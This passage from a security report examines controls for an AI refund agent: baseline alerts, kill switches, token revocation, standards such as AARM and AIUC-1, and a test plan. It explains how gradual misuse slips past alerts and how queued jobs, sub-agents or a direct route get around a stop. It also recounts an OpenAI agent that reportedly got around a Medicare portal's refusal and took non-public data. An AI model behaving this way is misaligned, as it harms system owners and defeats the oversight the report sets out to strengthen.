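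Slow misuse can stay within normal variation. Suppose the refund agent pays an average of 40 refunds a day, the daily number varies by chance following a Poisson distribution, and the retailer sets an alert at 60. There would be about one false alarm every 18 months. If fraudsters then added three false $45 claims a day from different accounts, they would take $4,050 in 30 days, with an 18 percent chance of setting off the alert. An alert at 50 would probably go off during that month, but it would also go off about every two weeks without any fraud.

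If a baseline follows recent behaviour, an attacker can also shift it by changing the agent's behaviour gradually. Suppose the software compares each day's refund count with the average of the previous seven days and raises an alert at 1.5 times that average. If refunds grew by 5 percent a day, each day's count would be only 1.21 times the average, so the alert would never go off. After 30 days the agent would be paying 173 refunds a day instead of 40. The $2,000 daily limit does not change with recent behaviour, so it would stop the growth on the eleventh day if refunds averaged $30.

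Baselines miss novel misuse when it doesn't change anything the software measures. If the agent leaked a customer's history in a free-text email to a courier, the number of emails and the order of the calls could look normal. The main measurements mosiddi lists for Microsoft's toolkit include decisions per second, trust scores and the state of circuit breakers. These help an operator see whether the controls are running, but the retailer would have to add its own measurements of money paid and data sent.

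An unusual day can also have an innocent cause. A recall of faulty kettles would set off most of these alerts even though the agent was doing what the retailer wanted. A baseline alert should therefore usually trigger human review or a lower limit, and the retailer should reserve automatic stops for events with no innocent explanation.

### Why 1 percent is a poor trigger for payments

The toolkit automatically restricts an agent when more than 1 percent of its actions violate policy. This rule comes from site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping online services running, in which a team sets an *error budget*, the share of failures it will accept. An error budget makes sense for a website on which one failed page does about as much harm as another, but an agent's actions vary far more in the harm they can do.

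Enough lookups could already keep 50 forbidden refunds from triggering this rule, and the possible loss grows with the size of each payment. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, nearly all of them lookups, and can transfer $50,000 at a time. Ten forbidden transfers could cost $500,000 but would not trigger the restriction, because they would be exactly 1 percent of the day's calls. The rule is too strict when an agent has made few calls. One forbidden lookup among its first 20 calls is a rate of 5 percent, which would trigger the restriction.

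When the policy engine blocks every forbidden call, violations are only failed attempts and do no harm. The percentage is then a reasonable warning that something has misled the agent. It matters much more when the engine only logs violations or a later check finds them. In both cases, the percentage leaves out payments that satisfy the rules, such as a refund for an invented crack.

The restriction lasts until the agent "recovers", according to mosiddi, who does not specify the period over which the toolkit counts violations. If it counted all actions since the agent started, an agent with 20 violations in 1,000 actions would return to a violation rate of 1 percent after 1,000 harmless lookups. It would regain its authority to make payments without any new evidence about how it handles them.

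The retailer should choose triggers by type of action and by possible harm:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One payment with no log entry | Stop all refunds and replace the payment key |
| One refund request without a valid ticket token | Stop the agent and revoke its tokens |
| Three denied refunds on one ticket | Send the ticket to a clerk |
| $1,000 in refunds within ten minutes | Hold further refunds until a clerk has checked them |
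| More than 1 percent of the last 1,000 lookups malformed | Tell the developers |

The percentage survives in the last row, where single errors are cheap and frequent.

### What each kind of stop leaves running

Suppose a clerk notices 15 refunds to newly opened accounts and uses the kill switch. The agent's process ends within a second, as ATF requires. But the agent has already queued another 15 refunds, and a separate program with its own credential pays them at five o'clock. A sub-agent that the agent started earlier is still working through tickets. Anyone who copied the agent's token can still use it from another machine.

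| Control | What it does | What it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Pauses the agent's calls after repeated failures | Valid tokens, queued jobs and other agents; the calls may resume automatically |
| Kill switch | Ends the agent's process | Valid tokens, queued jobs, sub-agents and payments in progress; other software may restart the process |
| Token revocation | Cancels the agent's credentials | The process itself, other keys it holds, and services that do not check for revocation |
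| Demotion | Narrows what the policy engine will allow next | Tokens with the old scopes, stored decisions and earlier approvals |
| Rollback | Restores saved files, settings or records | Emails, payments and other effects outside the restored system |
| Compensating action | Offsets an earlier action with a new one | Effects that nothing can offset, and the agent's authority to repeat the action |

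Revocation often takes effect later than people expect. A service can verify a signed token without contacting the authorisation server. This saves time, but the service can't detect that a token has been revoked, so it accepts the token until it expires. To avoid this, the refund server can check the token with the authorisation server on every call, or keep its own list of stopped agents.

The retailer should begin a shutdown at the refund server, where it can stop the money, and then work back to the agent:

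1. Set the refund server to refuse every refund that traces back to the agent, including queued refunds and requests from sub-agents.
2. Revoke the agent's refresh and access tokens, and remove its right to obtain new ones.
3. Pause the process and turn off any software that would restart it. Staff can copy its memory for the investigation before they end it.
4. Cancel queued jobs and stop the sub-agents.
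5. Compare the log with the payment provider's records to find payments still in progress.

The first step works only if each queued job carries the agent's identity and ticket token, and if the server checks the agent's authority when making the payment, even if it approved the job earlier.

Undoing what the agent has done is a separate task. Rollback suits a coding agent's files, but restoring a whole database would also erase legitimate changes others made in the meantime. Where nobody can restore the old state, the retailer needs compensating actions. In mosiddi's example, an agent drafts an email, sends it and updates a customer database. If the last step fails, the toolkit runs compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order. It cannot recall the email, so the compensation would presumably be a second email correcting the first.

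This mechanism responds to failed steps. In a successful fraud, the lookup, the refund and the email all work, so no compensation starts until a person or an alert flags the refund as wrong. The compensating action also needs permission to run. If the retailer has revoked the refund agent's tokens, a different program or a clerk has to cancel the payment, provided it hasn't gone through. The policy engine should check that cancellation request like any other.

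### The refund agent's exposure

A thief with a stolen token can take at most the refund rate multiplied by the maximum refund and by how long the token works. At 20 refunds a minute and $100 each, that is $2,000 a minute.

| Limit in force | Calculation | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token valid for 60 minutes | 20 × $100 × 60 | $120,000 |
| Token valid for 5 minutes | 20 × $100 × 5 | $10,000 |
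| Enforced cumulative cap | $2,000 for the day | $2,000 |

The token figures assume that the thief steals the token just after the authorisation server issues it, that nobody revokes it, and that the thief has no refresh token to renew it. They also leave out the rule that the clerk must approve refunds above $50. If the refund server enforced that rule, the thief could take only half as much per minute.

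Without a cap, a clerk who needs ten minutes to notice the refunds would also use the kill switch only after a loss of $20,000, however fast the switch works.

With the cap in force, a shorter token lifetime barely changes the loss from refunds, since the thief can reach $2,000 in the first minute. The shorter lifetime still protects customers' order records, which the cap does not cover. All of the agent's copies and sub-agents must share the cap, and the retailer must choose when it resets. If it resets at midnight, a thief who starts at 23:59 can take $2,000 before midnight and another $2,000 just after. Capping the total refunded in any 24-hour period would prevent this.

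A daily cap limits the loss for each day, so the total still depends on how many days pass before someone notices.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation and had set the agent to research public spending on medicine. As Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports, the portal refused the agent some information, and the agent found a way around the refusal. Government documents released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes, give most of the dates:

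| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal; in the United States it is still 18 June |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the agency takes the portal offline |
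| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The government announces it |

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to identify the breach and about another 29 to report it. Services Australia needed five more days to take the portal offline. If a thief who could renew the refund agent's token had stolen $2,000 a day for the 83 days before the email, the retailer would have lost $166,000, more than it could lose in an hour through an uncapped token.

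The agent obtained aggregate health statistics, some of them not public, and internal file names. It also read parts of the portal's program files and settings. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the information the agent took has since become public. In November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

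A kill switch could not have helped in June because nobody knew about the breach. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed records of billions of evaluation and training runs. The government's systems had also missed it, and the government's investigation was to examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

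Old records were useful to both sides. On 18 September, three months after the breach, the agency was still checking its logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI's email left out. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days could not have done this check.

Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI had since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly. This could speed up detection, but only if the monitoring can distinguish improper access from ordinary research. A baseline of websites visited might not have been enough in this case, because a public statistics portal is a normal place to look for medical spending figures.

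OpenAI attributed its delay in notifying people after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later conceded that it is better to notify people early with partial information. That seems right, since a system's owner can close a weakness or preserve logs before all the facts are known. By the time of the October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It had also confirmed that agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

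OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to make reporting mandatory. It has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but had not released the full report as of 11 November (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A parliamentary committee has since called for clear reporting deadlines, but its recommendations do not change the law (Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry*, 2026).

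A retailer that uses an outside company to host its refund agent can already require the host by contract to report suspected misuse within 24 hours, even if the facts are incomplete. The contract could also name a contact who will respond at night. OpenAI's email reached a public inbox at 2.42 in the morning, and the agency's security staff did not start work on it for almost 36 hours.

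## Testing the controls against guidance and standards

The retailer can compare its controls with guidance from the Five Eyes governments, the OWASP list of agent risks, a NIST standards initiative, the AARM specification for runtime checks, and AIUC-1, a private certification standard. None of these is law, but a contract can make any of them binding, for instance if the retailer requires its software supplier to hold a certificate.

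### What each document asks for

Agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five countries, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance includes a disclaimer that the material is general and that readers should not treat it as legal advice.

The guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading could rule out the refund agent, which moves money and reads purchase histories. The guidance sets no monetary limit for low-risk tasks, so the retailer has to decide what counts as low-risk and record its reasons.

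The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want an agent to present fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents, but this could give false reassurance if the agents share a model, because the same hidden text might mislead all of them.

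OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) links the first risk, agent goal hijack, to EchoLeak, an incident in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. The second risk is tool misuse, and the third is identity and privilege abuse. More than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to the list, which OWASP calls a "clear starting point". A reviewer can use it to notice a neglected risk, but not to check whether the retailer's $100 limit works.

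NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February with plans for voluntary guidelines, support for shared protocols, and research on agent identity and security. At launch, NIST was still collecting comments on agent security and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation, so the initiative had no requirements for suppliers to meet.

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, it requires safeguards that stop tool calls from taking unauthorised actions or reaching restricted information. Outside experts must evaluate those calls at least every three months.

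| Document | Authority levels | Check on each call | Sequence rules | Delegation | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Recommends gradual increases in autonomy; names no levels | Recommends a central policy decision for each request | Warns of unforeseen tool sequences; recommends explicit control flows | Recommends expiry times and a recorded chain of grants | Recommends removing extra rights when a sub-task ends |
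| OWASP list | Names privilege abuse as a risk | Names tool misuse as a risk | Names goal hijack as a risk | Names identity abuse as a risk | Names leaked credentials as a cause of harm |
| NIST initiative, at launch | None | None | None | Research on agent identity | None |
| AARM 1.0 | Classifies actions, not agents | Required before execution | Policy engine must receive the session's history | Must preserve identities; leaves authorisation across agents unsolved | Must check whether an identity is revoked; sets no time limit |
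| AIUC-1, tool-call requirements | Organisation defines the permitted scope | Requires safeguards; leaves the method open | Not named | Not named | Not named |

None of the five defines ordered authority levels like those in the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework. The retailer could take its levels from that framework and its tests from AARM.

### What AARM requires of a runtime check

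Herman Errico wrote AARM, and Vanta, a compliance software company, donated it to the Cloud Security Alliance. The web edition of Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026) describes version 1.0 as stable and published. In November 2026, the Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* page still said that the group "is developing" the specification. Both can be true, since Errico plans a second version with requirements for coordination between agents. A contract that requires AARM conformance should therefore name the version.

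Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, sets six mandatory requirements:

- **R1:** intercept every action before it runs, with the power to block it.
- **R2:** keep a history of the session and supply it to the policy engine.
- **R3:** compare each action with written policy and with the user's intent.
- **R4:** support five decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask a person, or defer.
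- **R5:** produce a signed receipt for every action.
- **R6:** tie each action to the user, the service account, the agent and the session.

A system that meets these six requirements qualifies as AARM Core. To qualify as AARM Extended, it must also track drift from the original request, export records to security software, and limit credentials to each action.

Deferring an action means holding it until more information arrives. If the order database has not yet returned the kettle's unrefunded balance, the system could wait for it without involving a clerk. If the wait times out, the system must deny the refund by default and must never allow it. When a request is waiting for a person, Errico recommends denial on timeout but does not require it. The retailer should require it in that case too.

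The intent requirement suits the refund agent poorly. In one of Errico's examples, a user asks an agent to clean up test data, and that request justifies a deletion the system would otherwise block. But the refund agent's requests come from customers, and paying a refund on a false claim for a cracked kettle would match the dishonest customer's intent. R3 makes conformance depend on detecting intent reliably, which the specification lists as an open research question.

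The optional measure of drift has a similar weakness. It converts the original request *r*₀ and the current action *a*ₙ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings, and calculates

*d*(*r*₀, *a*ₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(*r*₀), embed(*a*ₙ)).

A small *d* means the two are close in meaning. "Refund $38 for the kettle" and "refund $400 for the kettle" would probably have a small *d*, so this measure can't replace a limit on the refund amount.

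Each requirement comes with a verification test, but some tests are narrower than the requirements they check. For R1, the tester sets a rule that denies an action, submits a matching action, and confirms that the system blocks it and issues a receipt. The retailer's gateway would pass even if the agent held the payment provider's key and could bypass the gateway.

The specification is also inconsistent about failures. R1 forbids any mode that lets actions through without evaluation. But for checks built into the agent's own code, Errico lets the developer choose such a mode and only recommends against it. A tester should follow R1.

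### A test plan for the refund agent

A test program should send most of the requests itself, using the agent's credentials, so that the results don't depend on the model's behaviour. If testers asked the agent for a $400 refund and the model declined to propose it, they would not learn whether the refund limit is enforced. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

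The tests need a payment account that records refunds without moving money. If the retailer turned payments off, the provider would have no record of a refund that got past every check.

| Test | What the test program does | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-limit refund | Requests $100.01 on a valid order with enough unrefunded balance | The gateway denies it; with the gateway's amount rule turned off, the refund server denies it too | Both decisions and the rule behind each; the provider's record showing no payment |
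| Direct call that avoids the gateway | Sends a valid $38 refund from the agent's container to the refund server, then to the provider | The server refuses the call; the network blocks the connection to the provider | Server, firewall and provider records |
| Failed policy engine | Requests a valid $38 refund while the engine is stopped, returning errors or not answering | No payment; the ticket goes to a clerk | Times of the failure, the denial and the clerk's alert; the provider's record |
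| Expired approval | Submits an $80 refund 24 hours and one minute after a clerk approved it | A new approval request; no payment | The approval, both timestamps and the new decision |
| Forbidden read-then-send sequence | Reads an invented order history, then tries to send it to a courier's test mailbox | The read succeeds and the message fails | Both calls under one session number; the empty mailbox |
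| Delegated request beyond the user's rights | Has a trainee with a $30 limit request $38 through the refund agent and the payments agent | The refund server denies it, although both agents may refund $38 | The chain of tokens, the limit applied and the denial |
| Revocation during a task | Queues ten $10 refunds for different test customers and revokes the agent's authority after the third | None of the other seven goes through, whether it comes from a queue or a sub-agent | Time of the revocation; time of the last accepted refund; the provider's record |

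Each test needs a matching request that should succeed, because a system that refused everything would otherwise pass all seven. The two requests should differ in only one respect. A refund of exactly $100 should go to a clerk, and the $38 refund should succeed when it goes through the gateway with the engine working. The $80 refund should succeed if the agent submits it within 24 hours of the approval. A clerk with a $50 limit should be able to request the refund that the trainee could not.

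The same reasoning explains why the direct call is for $38. If the program requested $400 and the server refused, the tester could not tell whether the server had rejected the route or the amount.

The expected denial in the read-then-send test depends on the retailer's design. If couriers receive only a claim form with fixed fields, the form should reject the added text. If the agent can still write to couriers freely, the test should include a harmless message sent before the agent reads any history, and that message should arrive. The program should also send a paraphrase, such as a sentence about the customer's past delivery problems, because a filter that looks for copied text would miss it.

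The failed-engine test should continue after the engine restarts. A refund that was waiting must go through the full check again.

Revocation needs the most careful timing. If the refund server does not check for revocation and tokens last five minutes, an agent with a new token could make another 100 refunds after staff revoke its authority, so all seven remaining test refunds would go through.

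The tester should also leave one refund waiting for a clerk, revoke the agent's authority, and then approve the refund. The server should refuse to pay it. AARM's R6 requires a system to record the agent's identity when it submits an action and to preserve that identity while the action waits. R6 also requires a check for revocation, but it does not require the system to repeat the check before the action resumes, so a system could pass AARM's identity test and still pay this refund.

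For every test, the retailer should keep the date, the request, the decision, and the versions of the model, rules and tools. Most rows include the provider's record because a signed receipt of the decision does not show whether money moved.

Fixed rules produce the same result from the same facts, so running the amount test once for each release is enough. The revocation and engine tests need to be repeated at different moments, because a payment may already be in progress when the failure occurs. After the trial run, staff can repeat the over-limit test on the live system using the retailer's own order and card, so that the money goes back to the retailer if the limit fails.

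### Coverage claims and test counts

Security suppliers often match their products' features to the OWASP risks. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, for example, presents the company's continuous monitoring as a way to detect and prevent tool misuse and privilege abuse. Buyers can use such a match to decide which features to examine, but not to judge how many attacks those features stop. An over-limit refund, a refund on a stranger's order and a leak to a courier could all count as tool misuse, so a supplier whose product stopped only one of them could still claim to cover the risk.

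A claim to cover all ten risks has the same weakness for each risk. It also can't reflect the retailer's configuration. Microsoft's toolkit, for instance, has many protective features but allows every action if nobody loads a policy.

Aguardic, which sells compliance software, is unusually open about this division of work. It marks the requirement to prevent unauthorised agent actions as "Covered", but makes the customer responsible for listing the permitted tool calls. If the retailer permitted a tool that could refund any amount, the product could enforce the list perfectly and still allow a $5,000 refund.

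Counts of passing tests can be just as misleading. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* advertises 209 security tests and reports 100 percent coverage in the security category. The four requirements it lists in that category concern adversarial attacks, hostile inputs, input filtering and excessive output. It omits the requirement that matters most for the refund agent, the one on unauthorised actions that Aguardic mentions. The page also offers the software as a way to meet AIUC-1's requirement for third-party testing, but a company that runs the tests on its own agent is not a third party.

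A large set of tests can check the same thing repeatedly. For example, a program could test one refund rule 209 times by requesting every whole-dollar refund from $101 to $309. If the rule worked, all 209 tests would pass, but none would reveal a direct route to the payment provider that bypasses the rule.

The share of harmful requests that a check stops is the share that reach it multiplied by the share of those that it blocks. A test suite that sends every request through the gateway measures only the second number. Even if the gateway blocks every harmful request that reaches it, an attacker who knows a way around it will use that route every time, so none of the attacker's requests will reach the gateway or be stopped by it.

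### Independent evidence

AIUC-1 involves more outside scrutiny than a supplier's own test report. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps the applicant fix gaps, then tests the system in production for problems such as prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls. A separate audit of the evidence follows. BSI, a standards and certification company, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it audits the applicant's governance, policies and operational controls.

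AIUC publishes the standard, advises the applicant and runs the technical tests, so the final audit is the most independent part of the process. The audit's value still depends on the quality of the evidence AIUC supplies. A buyer should ask for the test results and the exact model, tools and permissions tested. A certificate for a supplier's refund agent would not cover a payment key that the retailer's developers later left in its environment.

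AIUC makes a similar point in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. For AI uses with material or high risk, it recommends a documented assurance conclusion about the specific deployment and functionally independent reviewers. The retailer could apply this to its test plan by having someone outside the agent's development team run the tests and sign the results.

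AARM's review is lighter. Under its *Conformance Requirements*, applicants run their system on real workloads, complete a testing protocol and submit the evidence. The specification's working group may take up to 14 days to report. Airia, which sells an AI gateway, announced in August 2026 that it had achieved conformance and described its enforcement as "independently verified" (Airia, 2026). That phrase somewhat overstates the review's independence, because the applicant compiles the evidence. The result also applies only to Airia's gateway, and a customer could still leave agents a way to bypass it.

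The Cloud Security Alliance is preparing tests that come closer to live conditions. They check whether an agent can bypass human approval and whether rollback works under pressure, according to TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls*. Campus Technology reports that the Alliance planned to develop the validation protocols between October and December 2026, as part of a project that runs until December 2027. The plan is promising, but it is not yet evidence that any product works.

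Singapore's AI safety institute and its South Korean counterpart tested agents for data leakage (Singapore AISI, 2026). Singapore AISI recommends evaluating capability and safety separately, so a completed task should not count as proof that the agent handled data properly. The tests covered how agents behave, so the retailer would still need to test the permission checks around its own agent.

Academic testing gives the clearest reason not to rely on a developer's figures. Ji and colleagues found a much higher miss rate for Claude Code's auto mode than Anthropic had reported, though on a different workload. Neither result predicts how often the refund server would pay a forbidden claim. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that many evaluation methods only partly reproduce real conditions and that small changes in wording can alter the results. Until better methods exist,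 the retailer's best evidence is failed attempts to get past the controls in its own deployment, made by a tester who has the agent's credentials and is allowed to look for other ways around them.
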